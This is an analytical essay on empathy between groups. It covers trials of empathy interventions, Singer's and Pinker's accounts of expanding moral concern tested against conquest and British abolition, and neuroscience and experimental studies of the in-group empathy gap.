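The evidence that a text can lower empathy is also inconsistent. The "limited" text did not lower scores in the second and third studies, and the statistical support for an effect in the first was weak. In the fourth study, its readers gave about 54 pence, compared with about 46 for readers of the "unlimited" text. The only encouraging result for donations came from the "normative" text in the third study, and it did not recur in the fourth, even though the researchers had strengthened the wording.

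The fifth study's support for Hasson is weaker than it first appears, because the "unlimited" text narrowed the empathy gap between parties by lowering voters' empathy for their own side. After the investment text, voters' empathy scores were 0.29 standard deviations higher for the family from their own party than for the other family. After the "unlimited" text, the gap was only 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, but scores for the other party's family had barely changed. Readers of the "unlimited" text were also less supportive of helping the other party's family than readers of the investment text.

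### The original researcher's objection

Hasson replied in a signed comment in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*. He objects that only the fifth study directly compared each person's empathy for insiders and outsiders, as his own work had. The other four compared different people, without first measuring how empathic they were. He adds that a text about losing money may put readers in a bad mood, which makes it a poor neutral baseline. In his view, the "limited" text's effect in the first study supports the idea that beliefs about empathy matter. He also argues that the results came closer to his own as the studies' designs became more like his.

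The complaint about baselines is not very damaging. Tagesson and colleagues assigned people to texts at random, with about 140 to 260 people per text, so the groups probably didn't differ much in empathy beforehand. The fifth study also included Hasson's control text, a plain definition of empathy, and found no difference between people who read it and people who read the investment text.

Hasson's last point is better. Compared with his control text, the "unlimited" text lowered empathy for the reader's own side by 0.08 standard deviations and raised it for the other side by 0.08. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, but a small benefit is still possible. His original third study also took place in Israel, with Jewish and Arab targets, and Tagesson and colleagues accept that the text might work better where group boundaries are sharper. All the new studies were online, which a reviewer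 criticized, but so were the two Hasson studies they were meant to repeat.

### Praise for being empathic

Researchers can also try to increase empathy by appealing to people's wish to look good. *The effect of praise from peers on empathy and political inclusion* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2026) tested whether praise for empathy would make White Americans more empathic toward Black and Latino Americans. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File*, the researchers planned to show participants a colorful cloud of approving words from their peers.

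In the main experiment, with 5,303 people, praise did not lead participants to choose empathy more often, and it did not change their self-reported empathy or their attitudes overall. It did make them more likely to write to the government in support of racial equality. This was a small change in behavior, and a reviewer of the study's plan had pointed out that the tasks took little effort.

So praise changed what people did but not what they said they felt. Perhaps they wanted to live up to the compliment, and writing a letter was easier than feeling something for a stranger.

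Groups also differ in what they praise. Lo and colleagues ran another experiment, with 4,404 people, in which the praise came from supporters of the participant's own party. In a pilot study, praise from fellow Democrats had encouraged empathy, while praise from fellow Republicans had no clear effect or a negative one. The wish to belong can therefore reduce empathy for outsiders if one's own side doesn't admire it.

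### What is left of the view

Zaki and Cameron are probably right that people choose when to empathize. People walk around a charity table to avoid it, and in experiments they choose the deck of cards that doesn't ask for empathy, even when empathizing would take only a little effort. *Empathy at the Gates* argues from findings like these that empathy's biases may come from incentives and not from empathy itself. This is plausible for strangers in general but mostly an inference for rival groups, because the choice experiments have not shown that people avoid empathizing with outsiders more than with others.

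The evidence is weaker for the hopeful part of the view, at least as a promise of quick results. Programs that demand more of people have done somewhat better. *Can Text Messages Increase Empathy and Prosocial Behavior?* reports a trial of a 14-day text-message program with 90 participants. The messages increased concern and helping, but recipients' ratings of their own empathy fell relative to those of people who got other messages. *Effectiveness of mindfulness-based interventions on empathy*, a pooled analysis, found a gain of about 0.41 standard deviations from in-person training and no reliable gain from online training, though only two of the studies were online. But these programs aimed at empathy in general, and the Stanford lessons show that such gains do not necessarily extend to other groups.

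Asking people to imagine a particular outsider's feelings can work better. Zaki and Cikara note that it can increase concern for a stigmatized person and even for others in that person's group. They also warn that groups in active conflict need a more careful approach than most programs take. Weisz and colleagues report that perspective taking can make people more selfish when they are competing. Sustained contact between groups may change motives more deeply than a lesson can, but it also changes much else in people's lives.

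Bloom's practical advice could therefore be right even if Zaki's explanation is better. A charity that needs donations for foreign refugees this month can't wait for its donors to develop new motives. It may do better to ask for something they will do whether or not they share the refugees' feelings, as Lo's participants did when they wrote their letters.

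## Conquest, abolition and the view that moral concern expands

People can treat strangers better without feeling more for them, as Lo's letter writers did. Some thinkers believe much moral progress has happened this way, with argument, law and trade widening the moral circle even where empathy stayed narrow. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks reasoning itself pushes people to widen the circle, and the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the historical record shows that they have. Conquest is a hard test for both views because a conqueror can harm outsiders for profit with little fear of revenge.

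### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) compares reasoning to an escalator that rises out of sight. The first people who cut notches in a stick to keep count had no idea that counting leads to fractions and square roots, but each step follows from the one before. Singer thinks ethics grew in a similar way out of social animals' instincts to help their relatives and return favors.

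His example is a quarrel over nuts. A woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe gathered, but says that nobody may take hers. When the others ask why the two cases differ, "Because I gain" won't satisfy them, so she needs a reason the whole group could accept. She might say that her skill as a warrior entitles her to a bigger share. This reason benefits her, but it commits her to giving any equally good warrior the same share, and to taking less herself once her skill declines.

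In Singer's account, moral concern at first protects only members of the tribe. He quotes a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC that praises a man for killing seven enemies and also for bringing sorrow to nobody on earth. He argues that people can't stop there, because someone who has accepted that "it benefits me" and "it benefits my village" are not moral reasons has no good ground for accepting "it benefits my society." He expects reasoning beings to notice the inconsistency and, over generations, remove it. The end point is equal consideration of interests, which gives the pain of a stranger or an animal the same weight as one's own.

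But a nationalist can say that every country should put its own people first, which treats all countries alike and doesn't require him to claim that his own matters more. Singer similarly accepts that parents may favor their own children as long as other parents may do the same. He would reply that any such rule has to be good for everyone it affects. That reply is strong against a conqueror, whose victims lose far more than he gains, but weaker against ordinary communal morality, because countries may be better at looking after their own people than anyone else's. The argument therefore supports a ban on harming strangers better than it supports a duty to help them as much as one's own people.

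Singer's argument also depends on denying that a moral rule could be true regardless of how it affects anyone's interests. In 1981 he found the idea of such truths mysterious. In a preface to the 2011 edition he says he has become more open to objective truth in ethics, which makes this step less secure.

As evidence that moral concern expands, Singer describes a law once common in Europe that let the state confiscate a foreigner's property when he died. Revolutionary France abolished it in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon later limited the benefit to people whose own countries treated foreigners equally well, and France lifted that limit in 1819. Singer also cites Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in America. Myrdal noticed that when people argue in public, they appeal to principles about all human beings because the different sides share those principles. White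 Americans who favored segregation therefore had to keep defending it against ideals they claimed to hold.

### Pinker's history

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argues that most kinds of violence have declined over the centuries, with serious interruptions. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, European states largely gave up judicial torture, the execution of heretics and legal slavery. Pinker attributes the decline to several causes. Courts and police make private revenge less necessary. Trade makes other people more valuable alive than dead. Literacy lets readers see the world as someone unlike them does, and novels written as the letters of servants and other ordinary people became popular not long before many of the reforms. He also borrows Singer's idea of reason as an escalator. Like Bloom, he doubts that empathy alone could have caused these changes,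 and he also credits self-control, fairness and the idea of rights.

Falling violence is imperfect evidence of wider concern, since a robber can stop attacking travelers because he fears hanging, without caring about them any more than before. Courts and trade also give the most protection to people who can sue, or who have something to sell and are free to refuse a bad price. People facing an invading army usually can't rely on either.

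### Spanish America

Estimates of the Americas' population in 1492 vary greatly, but many researchers think it fell by around 90% over the next century or so, a loss of tens of millions of people. Imported diseases killed most of them. War, forced labor and hunger killed many others and left people less able to survive the diseases.

Some Spaniards objected early. In a 1511 sermon, the friar Antonio de Montesinos asked the colonists of Hispaniola whether the Indians were not human beings with rational souls. Bartolomé de las Casas, who had lived off Indian labor, gave it up and campaigned against it for about fifty years. In 1542 the Crown issued the New Laws, which banned the enslavement of Indians and would have gradually ended the colonists' right to tribute and labor from Indian communities. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy, and Charles V withdrew the clause that would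 have stopped colonists from passing this right to their heirs.

In 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests while a panel of theologians and lawyers met at Valladolid to decide whether such conquests were just. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had never been to the Americas, argued that the Indians were natural slaves in Aristotle's sense and that war would end human sacrifice and make conversion easier. Las Casas answered that the Indians were plainly rational, that war would kill more innocent people than sacrifice did, and that Christians must convert by persuasion. The debate ended in 1551, and the judges never issued a joint verdict. In 1573 new royal rules replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification" and set some limits on violence. The objectors had won legal protections, but officials far from Spain often failed to enforce them, and the Indian population kept falling.

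For years, Las Casas did not extend his concern for the Indians to Africans. Early in his campaign, he recommended that the colonies import enslaved Africans to spare the Indians. He later regretted this bitterly.

### The Moriori

In November and December 1835, about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. According to The Spinoff's *The Moriori myth and why it's still with us*, the tribes had recently lost their own land in the Musket Wars. The Moriori, who lived on the islands, followed a law of peace handed down from an ancestor named Nunuku. Te Tari Whakatau, the New Zealand government's office for treaty settlements, records that some Moriori wanted to fight, but two elders, Torea and Tapata, urged them to keep the law. The invaders then killed about 300 people, roughly one in six, and enslaved the rest, following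 what Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* explains was their own custom for claiming land. The Moriori had applied their law of peace to outsiders whose customs did not require them to do the same.

Enslavement and disease killed far more Moriori than the invasion did. The elders' records, which Te Ara cites, list 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, including some from *kongenge*, or despair. Only 101 Moriori were left in 1862.

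The main objectors were the Moriori themselves. The British Crown knew of their enslavement by 1842, according to its *Crown Apology* (Moriori.co.nz, 2020), but did nothing for many years. *Moriori* (Solomon, 2019) says that missionaries had convinced the elders that the government would listen to them. In 1862, 30 elders wrote to Governor George Grey asking for freedom and the return of their land, arguing that they were the original inhabitants. The resident magistrate proclaimed their release in 1863, although Te Ara's *Chatham Islands from the 1860s to the 1980s* dates the official end of slavery to 1858 and says the practice continued afterward. The petitions may have helped free the survivors, but they did not recover the land. In 1870 a court awarded the Moriori less than 3% of it, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, and by 1901 only 31 Moriori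 remained on the islands. The settlement that Parliament passed in 2021 included the apology and, RNZ (2021) reported, $18 million.

### The Congo Free State

From 1885 to 1908, King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his private possession. His agents and their soldiers forced villagers to gather wild rubber, often by holding the women hostage until the men had met a quota. They burned villages that resisted, and soldiers cut off hands to prove that they had used their bullets on people. Nobody had taken a census, so estimates of the death toll range from about one million to ten million or more. Most estimates include deaths from hunger and disease as well as killings.

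George Washington Williams, a Black American historian, published an open letter to Leopold in 1890 after visiting the colony. Missionaries photographed mutilated villagers, and in 1904 the British government published a damning report by its consul, Roger Casement. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, had noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back with little except guns and ammunition, so hardly anyone could be paying for the rubber. He helped found the Congo Reform Association, which appealed to common humanity and to the free trade that Leopold had promised other countries.

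This campaign changed more than the Spanish or Moriori objections did. In 1908 Belgium took the colony away from Leopold, and the worst abuses declined, though forced labor continued for decades. Morel sympathized with Africans but did not treat them as equals. In 1920 he wrote a pamphlet attacking France for stationing African soldiers in Germany that portrayed the soldiers as sexual savages.

The Valladolid debate gives Singer some support. Charles V's advisers felt that benefit to Spain was not enough to justify conquest, and they demanded a reason that could apply to anyone. But Sepúlveda was able to offer one. People who have to justify harming outsiders can claim that the outsiders are less rational or less human, so the demand for reasons can itself encourage dehumanization. Singer could answer that such claims are false and that argument will eventually expose them, but the argument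 was moving too slowly to help the Indians who were dying in the meantime.

The cases fit less well with the causes Pinker proposes. Spain and Belgium had courts, merchants and many educated people, and trade in silver and rubber gave them a motive for forced labor. Pinker's defenders can fairly reply that he means voluntary trade. Literacy did help Leopold's critics, whose reports and photographs reached readers who had never met anyone from the Congo. Those readers also had little money at stake, whereas the Spanish Crown depended on the colonists it was trying to restrain.

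### What abolition cost Britain

British abolition is the best case for the expanding circle because Britain gave up a profitable business to benefit people who could offer it almost nothing in return. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's colonies. The Royal Navy also spent decades chasing other countries' slave ships.

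Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive moral effort by any country in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease, and that it cost 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries' foreign aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23% of national income from 1975 to 1996.

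| Loss to Britain | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trading and supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work against the trade | 0.05% |

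The items add up to 1.95%, and they match the published total only if exports to West Africa are left out. The historian Alan Lester makes the more serious objection that only the 0.05% was spent on suppressing the trade. Most of the rest is income that Britain would have earned by continuing to buy, sell and exploit people. Lost profit is still a reasonable measure of how much the harm would have paid, and so of how much restraint it took to stop, though it does seem odd to praise a country for giving up income from wrongdoing.

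Britain's direct spending on abolition was large too. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the £20 million that Parliament paid to slave owners at about 5% of a year's national output. The slaves got nothing. The article also summarizes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that patrols against slavery took up more than 14% of the fleet at their peak, around 1850. The navy captured about 1,600 ships carrying about 150,000 captives. Ideology best explained how members of Parliament voted on whether to end the patrols.

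According to Lester, officials then forced at least 8,000 of the captives into military service and bound many others to up to 14 years of unpaid work as "apprentices." Later, officials shipped thousands to the Caribbean, where planters were short of labor. Britain had come to think that nobody should own these people, but not that they should decide where to live or whom to work for.

### Why Britain paid

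Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain ended the slave trade because its sugar colonies were in decline. If he was right, abolition cost Britain little and is weak evidence that moral concern grew. Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that slavery was near its peak value in 1807, and that public pressure made Parliament act against the country's economic interests.

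The argument continued in 2012, when The New York Review of Books printed an exchange between the economic historian Barbara Solow and the historian David Brion Davis. Solow defended Williams with research by David Beck Ryden, who found London warehouses full of sugar that nobody would buy. Davis answered that Ryden had often overlooked how the war with Napoleon affected exports, and that Britain's share of the Atlantic sugar market peaked in 1806–07. He also pointed out that Ryden himself limited the decline to a few years and rejected Williams's belief that slave labor was inefficient. Davis has the stronger case, and most specialists agree with him that economic decline did not end the slave trade.

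Kaufmann and Pape note that by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery wrong because it violated everyone's right to liberty, but for decades they did almost nothing about it. In Asterisk's interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a historian of abolition describes the same gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it. This is a difficulty for Singer, since the British had accepted a universal principle and still bought sugar produced by slaves.

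According to Kaufmann and Pape, people acted for more parochial reasons. The core of the movement came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, whom the law barred from universities and many public offices. They saw the slave owners, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system. The Church itself owned two slave plantations on Barbados, and colonial authorities persecuted the missionaries whom Dissenters sent to the slaves. Many Dissenters also believed that God punished whole nations, and some thought the loss of the American colonies had been a warning. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen told the British to look to Africa and the West Indies for the source of God's anger. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that people accepted the cost of abolition because they were trying to save England.

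Speeches are uncertain evidence of motive, because even a campaigner who cared about Africans had good reason to tell indifferent listeners that England was in danger. Kaufmann and Pape also mention 769 cutlers from Sheffield who petitioned against the slave trade in 1789. The cutlers gave the trade's inhumanity as their reason, although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

Besides conviction, the abolitionists needed political luck. In 1807 the governing elite could satisfy a popular demand without conceding reforms it feared more, such as a wider vote. After the vote widened in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate and often held the balance between the parties. Lester concludes from this bargaining that abolition was really self-interest. Kaufmann and Pape don't go that far, since they find that abolition cost the movement's own supporters money.

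Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, find that both economic interests and values contributed to abolition. They collected about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade from 1788 to 1833, and found that places sent more petitions as they industrialized. In Parliament, industrialists were more likely than other members to vote against slavery. Only one industrialist had a link to plantations, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests. But only 7% of titled members had such links, and they were no more supportive of abolition, so money can't be the whole explanation. Industrialists also used more words associated with moral universalism, such as those about harm and fairness, even when the subject wasn't slavery. Counting words is a crude way to measure values, but the pattern suggests that abolition succeeded partly because people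 with wider sympathies and little financial stake in slavery were gaining power.

### Whether universalism was an accident

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, draw a bleaker lesson from abolition. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the end of slavery owed much to the Christian belief that God made all human beings and sees them as equals. They would like to think people would have reached universalism some other way, but they don't think history happened that way. They add that nobody knows whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a religion that supports it.

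The Quakers and Methodists fit this account well. Figueroa and Fouka found that being a Quaker predicted membership of the antislavery society more strongly than being a manufacturer did. But Christians had lived with slavery for most of their history, and both Sepúlveda and Las Casas argued as Christians. The belief was evidently not enough without the politics and the economic changes.

It may not have been necessary either. Religious affiliation did not explain the universalist language of industrialists in Parliament. In China, the followers of Mozi taught impartial care for everyone centuries before Christianity existed, and the Stoics of Greece and Rome regarded all rational beings as fellow citizens. Neither school ended slavery, but people in Haiti ended it there by revolting in 1791 and defeating the armies France sent to restore it, and they did not need British Dissenters to teach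 them that they deserved to be free.

Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore more persuasive about the abolitionist movement than about the idea of universalism. Several cultures invented universalism, but few countries that profited from slavery had a mass campaign against it by people who were not themselves enslaved. There are too few cases to tell how often such a campaign would arise.

### Circles that shrink

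The expansion of moral concern can also reverse. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again only in 1848. Davis refers to a "reversion" to forced labor on a huge scale in the twentieth century, which was also a century of genocide. Lester quotes the historian Nancy Stepan's observation that racism was gaining ground in European thought just as abolitionists were winning the battle against slavery.

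Singer says that reasoning expands unless opposing forces crush it, and that generations may pass without progress. Legal slavery has disappeared almost everywhere, which is hard to explain if moral circles only drift at random. But Singer sets no limit on how long a setback can last, so his theory is little help in predicting how a powerful group will treat a weaker one within any particular lifetime.

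## How large the empathy gap between groups is

Experiments can measure how much less an ordinary person feels for an outsider than for an insider, at least for small misfortunes. The history of conquest shows how badly people can treat outsiders, but it doesn't measure this gap. If the gap is large and automatic, most people will neglect outsiders without meaning to, but if it is small and depends on circumstances such as competition, changing those circumstances could shrink it. The best-known evidence that the gap is automatic comes from brain studies of race, while experiments with invented teams show that its size depends on the relationship between the groups.

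### Brain responses to others' pain

In *Do You Feel My Pain?* (2009), Xu, Zuo and colleagues scanned the brains of 33 Chinese and White students while they watched videos of Chinese and White faces. In some videos a needle went into the person's cheek, and in others a cotton swab touched it. In both groups of students, the anterior cingulate cortex, one of the regions that respond to pain, reacted more strongly to the needle when the face belonged to the student's own race.

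Avenanti, Sirigu and Aglioti (2010), in *Racial bias reduces empathic sensorimotor resonance with other-race pain*, tested whether people's brains respond differently to pain in someone of another race. They sent magnetic pulses into the part of the brain that moves the hand, which makes the hand muscles twitch. The twitch normally weakens when someone watches a needle go into another person's hand, as if the watcher were feeling the pain. It weakened when Black and White participants watched a needle enter a hand of their own color, but not a hand of the other color.

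Avenanti and colleagues tested whether people react less to other races only because they see them less often. They showed participants bright violet hands, which, as National Geographic's *Racial bias weakens our ability to feel someone else's pain* points out, could hardly be less familiar. Participants reacted to the violet hands, so unfamiliarity did not seem to explain why they failed to react to the other race. The failure was also greater in people with more implicit racial bias, a preference that shows up in quick reactions but not in what people say about themselves.

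*Their pain is not our pain*, a later brain-scanning study of 27 people, weakens the evidence from the violet hands. The insula, another region that responds to pain, reacted more strongly to hands of the participant's own race than to either other-race or violet hands. Signs of bodily arousal followed the same pattern. Unfamiliarity may therefore cause part of the gap. Racial bias still seemed to matter, because participants with more implicit bias showed a larger difference between the left insula's responses to own-race and other-race pain.

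These reactions begin before people have time to think about them. The neuroscientist Shihui Han, who worked on the 2009 study, writes in *Neurocognitive Basis of Racial Ingroup Bias in Empathy* (2018) that the brain can respond to another person's pain about 150 milliseconds after the picture appears. But a fast response can still depend on what someone is doing or feeling. Han cites experiments in which brain responses to others' pain grew when participants paid attention to it, and responses to others' emotions shrank when participants had to memorize numbers. Fear can also affect empathy. In *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain* (2025), unpleasant pictures of animals, unrelated to race, reduced Chinese participants' empathy for the pain of people of another race.

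### The problem of small samples

Thirty-three people is a small sample, but many brain studies have used fewer. *A Meta-Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies on In-Group and Out-Group Categorization* (2026) pools 30 studies of group bias in empathy. Half of those studies had about 20 participants or fewer, and the largest had 58.

A study with 20 participants can easily miss a modest empathy gap, and it will exaggerate any modest gap it finds. Suppose people respond more strongly to insiders than to outsiders by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. With 20 participants, an ordinary statistical test detects the difference only if the measured gap is nearly half a standard deviation. About one study in seven would get that result by luck, and each of those would report a gap more than twice the true size. If journals prefer positive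 findings, readers will mostly see the exaggerated results. The problem is worse in brain-scan studies because researchers test thousands of locations at once and need a stricter threshold to avoid false positives.

Pooling the studies gives some evidence that the differences are more than noise. The 2026 analysis and *Brain Functional Networks of Intergroup Empathy Bias* (Sun, Zhou and Jiang, 2025), a smaller analysis of 19 studies, both found that differences between groups tended to appear in the left insula, among other places. But both analyses map where studies have reported differences, and a study that finds no difference adds nothing to the map. They can therefore show where brain responses to groups differ, but not how large the difference is.

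*Ethnicity, minority status, and inter-group bias* (Saarinen, Keltikangas-Järvinen and Ravaja, 2023), the largest pooled analysis of ethnicity, combined 50 sets of brain scans from 1,211 people. Members of ethnic majorities responded differently to minority faces than to majority faces, but some brain regions responded more strongly to minority faces. Most of these regions are involved in face processing, attention or perspective taking. Members of minorities showed no bias in either direction.

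This doesn't refute the studies of pain, because Saarinen and colleagues included any study that showed people faces from their own group and another, whether or not anyone in the pictures was suffering. The result for minorities is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from 246 people, most of them recent immigrants and many of them students, compared with 945 people from majorities. Avenanti's team did find a bias in Black participants. Still, the analysis is a reason not to treat every racial difference in a brain scan as a difference in empathy.

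### Invented teams

Races differ in status, wealth and history, so studies of race can't easily show what causes the gap. Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014), in *Their pain gives us pleasure*, avoided this problem by inventing groups. In the first of their five online experiments, people took a short personality test and were told they were on a team called the Eagles or one called the Rattlers, but the researchers had assigned them at random. Both teams were solving puzzles for a cash bonus. Some participants read that only the first team to complete 100 tasks would get the money. Others read that everyone would get it once the two teams had completed 200 tasks between them. A third group read that each team could earn it separately by completing 100.

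Participants then read about 16 small events in the lives of people on both teams, such as getting soaked by a taxi driving through a puddle or eating a really good sandwich. None of the events affected the contest. After each one, participants used one slider to rate how bad it made them feel and another to rate how good it made them feel.

The table shows how differently they felt about the two teams. Zero means no difference, and larger numbers mean a larger difference relative to how much the answers varied.

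| Feeling | Teams competing | Teams independent | Teams cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling worse about a teammate's misfortune | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Feeling better about a teammate's good luck | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| More pleasure at the other team's misfortune | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| More displeasure at the other team's good luck | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The differences of 0.12 or less are too small to distinguish from zero. Competition therefore produced both a wide empathy gap and schadenfreude, while cooperation nearly removed both. When the researchers asked another 57 people how the person in each story would feel, they gave similar answers for both teams, so competition changed only what people felt, not their understanding of how a rival would feel.

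The contrast between the columns may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers excluded 74 people who gave the wrong answer when asked how the teams were related. Nearly all of them were in the independent or cooperating conditions and thought the teams were competing. Excluding them left those conditions with the people least inclined to see the teams as rivals. The mistake also suggests that people often assume groups are rivals even after being told otherwise.

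An empathy gap between two teams can mean that people feel unusually strong empathy for their own side or unusually little for the other. To find out which, Cikara and colleagues ran a second experiment with 48 people, all in the competing condition, and added stories about people on neither team. Participants felt as bad about these strangers' misfortunes as about their teammates', and much less bad about their rivals'. They also took the most pleasure in rivals' misfortunes. The gap therefore came from antipathy toward the outgroup, not extra empathy for teammates. On average, participants still felt more bad than good when something unpleasant happened to a rival.

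The empathy gap also seems to extend to politics. PsyPost's *Study finds liberals show less empathy to political opponents than conservatives do* describes four studies in which people felt less empathy for political opponents than for their own side or for people with no stated politics. The gap was wider among liberals, who felt less empathy for conservatives than conservatives felt for them.

Telling people that their team was ahead or had won did not narrow the empathy gap, though it should have if people dislike rivals because they fear losing to them. Cikara and colleagues told 45 people partway through the contest that their team had pulled ahead, and told 49 others that it had won outright. After a victory, participants' answers about misfortunes still differed between the two teams by about 7% of the slider's length. This gap is small, but it remained when the losing team was no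 longer a threat.

Changing how the groups looked was more effective. In the last experiment, 72 people saw a diagram that supposedly showed the connections among all the players, with each team's members as dots of one color. Some saw two separate clusters, and others saw the colors mixed together. The teams were still competing, but the mixed diagram cut the gap in feeling bad about misfortunes from 0.90 to 0.43 and the gap in schadenfreude from 0.64 to 0.35. It did not reduce displeasure at the other team's good luck. The exact figures are unreliable with so few participants, but the result is weak evidence that rivals are easier to feel for when they don't look like a unified group.

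Competition might also explain why brain studies of race have found different results. Cikara and colleagues compare the 2009 study, in which White participants responded less to Asian faces in pain than to White ones, with another study in which White participants responded equally to Black and White people's suffering. They suggest that White Americans see Asians as stronger competitors than Black people. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. It is also hard to reconcile with Avenanti's experiment, in which White participants did not react to the pain of Black hands.

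### Race and teams together

If new teams can create an empathy gap, they may also override an old one. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group*, report that arbitrary teams changed the difference between the brain's responses to the pain of Chinese and Western people. Other brain studies have found no such effect.

South Africa is a harder test because of its history of apartheid. In *(Not) part of the team*, Deist and Fourie (2023) recruited 60 White students at a historically White university. Each student estimated the number of dots on a screen and then joined a team called the Eagles, supposedly because of their estimate. The Eagles and a second team, the Leopards, both had Black and White members and did not compete with each other. The students saw photographs of people from both teams and read about events in their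 lives, such as cutting a foot on broken glass. They rated from 1 to 9 how sorry and how good each event made them feel.

| Person in physical pain | How sorry | How good |
|---|---|---|
| White, own team | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| White, other team | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Black, own team | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Black, other team | 6.4 | 3.0 |

The students felt about as sorry for a Black teammate as for a White member of the other team. Their empathy ratings differed by roughly 0.8 points by race and 0.7 by team. Being on the same team raised their empathy for Black and White people equally, so the racial gap in empathy stayed the same, but it did narrow the racial gap in schadenfreude at physical pain. Half of the students had first seen diagrams suggesting that Black and White students disagreed sharply about land reform and jobs, but this did not change their ratings.

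Deist and Fourie had expected the teams to reduce the racial gap, partly because people have more control over what they say than over how their brains respond. Their explanation for the failure is that race still matters too much in South Africa for an arbitrary team to displace it. That is reasonable, but one study with no comparison country can't confirm it. The students also rated their identification with the Eagles at 7.16 out of 9 and with the Leopards at 2.15. That is surprisingly strong loyalty to come from a dot-counting task, and some of them may have answered as they thought a good team member should.

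Students who said that avoiding prejudice was personally important to them felt much sorrier for Black people in pain, with a correlation of 0.75. Those who avoided prejudice mainly because of social pressure felt less sorry. The gap was clear, but students were far from indifferent, rating their sympathy above 6 out of 9 even for the least favored person in the table.

### Whether the gap affects conduct

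Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010), in *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, tested whether the empathy gap affects how people treat others. Soccer fans could take half of another man's electric shocks, or refuse and either watch a soccer video or watch him suffer. Big Think reports that the volunteers were 16 men from a Zurich fan club, and that the supposed fans who got the shocks were students working with the researchers.

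The fans helped one of their own more often than they helped a rival, but the difference was not huge. They chose to watch someone suffer in only 9 of 144 decisions. Fans whose insula responded strongly to a fellow fan's pain, and who said they felt concern for him, were more likely to help him. Refusing to help a rival was correlated with a low opinion of him and with activity in a reward region of the brain. Some fans therefore seem to have refused out of dislike and not merely because they felt nothing, which fits the finding about the Eagles and Rattlers. But with 16 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could detect only strong correlations and probably overstates their strength.

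Han cites studies of American emergency departments in which Black patients, including children, were less likely than White patients to get painkillers. In one experiment, White undergraduates and nursing professionals watched videos of real patients in pain. They reported more empathy and recommended more pain treatment for the White patients, and participants with larger empathy gaps also had larger treatment gaps. This correlation doesn't prove that empathy caused the difference in treatment. Doctors also tend to underestimate Black patients' pain, according to a survey Han mentions, and a doctor who thinks a patient is in less pain will prescribe less, however much empathy she feels.

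Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe studied more hostile relationships in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (2017). They asked Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees, and Greeks about Germans. In all three samples, people who felt more empathy for the outgroup were more willing to help it and less willing to accept passive harm, which means letting people suffer when one could prevent it. Empathy for their own group predicted the opposite. Both patterns held after the researchers controlled for each person's general concern for others.

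This means two equally empathetic Hungarians could take opposite views of refugees, depending on how they divided their empathy between insiders and outsiders. A program that raises empathy for everyone could also leave attitudes toward the outgroup unchanged, because the extra empathy for insiders would offset the extra empathy for outsiders. But these are correlations, and attitudes could also shape empathy, since someone who already wants the border closed has a reason not to dwell on what happens to the people outside it.

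In a national survey by American political scientists, people with more empathic concern as a personality trait favored their own party more strongly, although they were less likely to avoid contact with the other side. In another study, students read about protesters who shut down a political speech and hit a bystander with a sign. Students who scored high on empathic concern showed more partisan bias than others, both in whether they thought the speaker should be silenced and in how much they enjoyed the bystander's misfortune.

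Researchers in the Netherlands repeated both parts of this work. Among 1,258 Dutch adults, those with more empathic concern again liked their favorite party more and their least favorite party less. The experiment, with 438 students, gave weaker support for the American findings. Concerned students wanted to silence opponents more than allies, but this bias did not grow steadily with concern. There was no sign of partisan schadenfreude, though the sample was too small to rule it out. Students who habitually tried to see things from other people's point of view showed less bias, and those who did so most showed none. The American survey had not found a clear benefit of this kind. Researchers in both countries measured people's personalities but did not change them, so something else about caring people, such as how seriously they take politics, may explain why they are more partisan.

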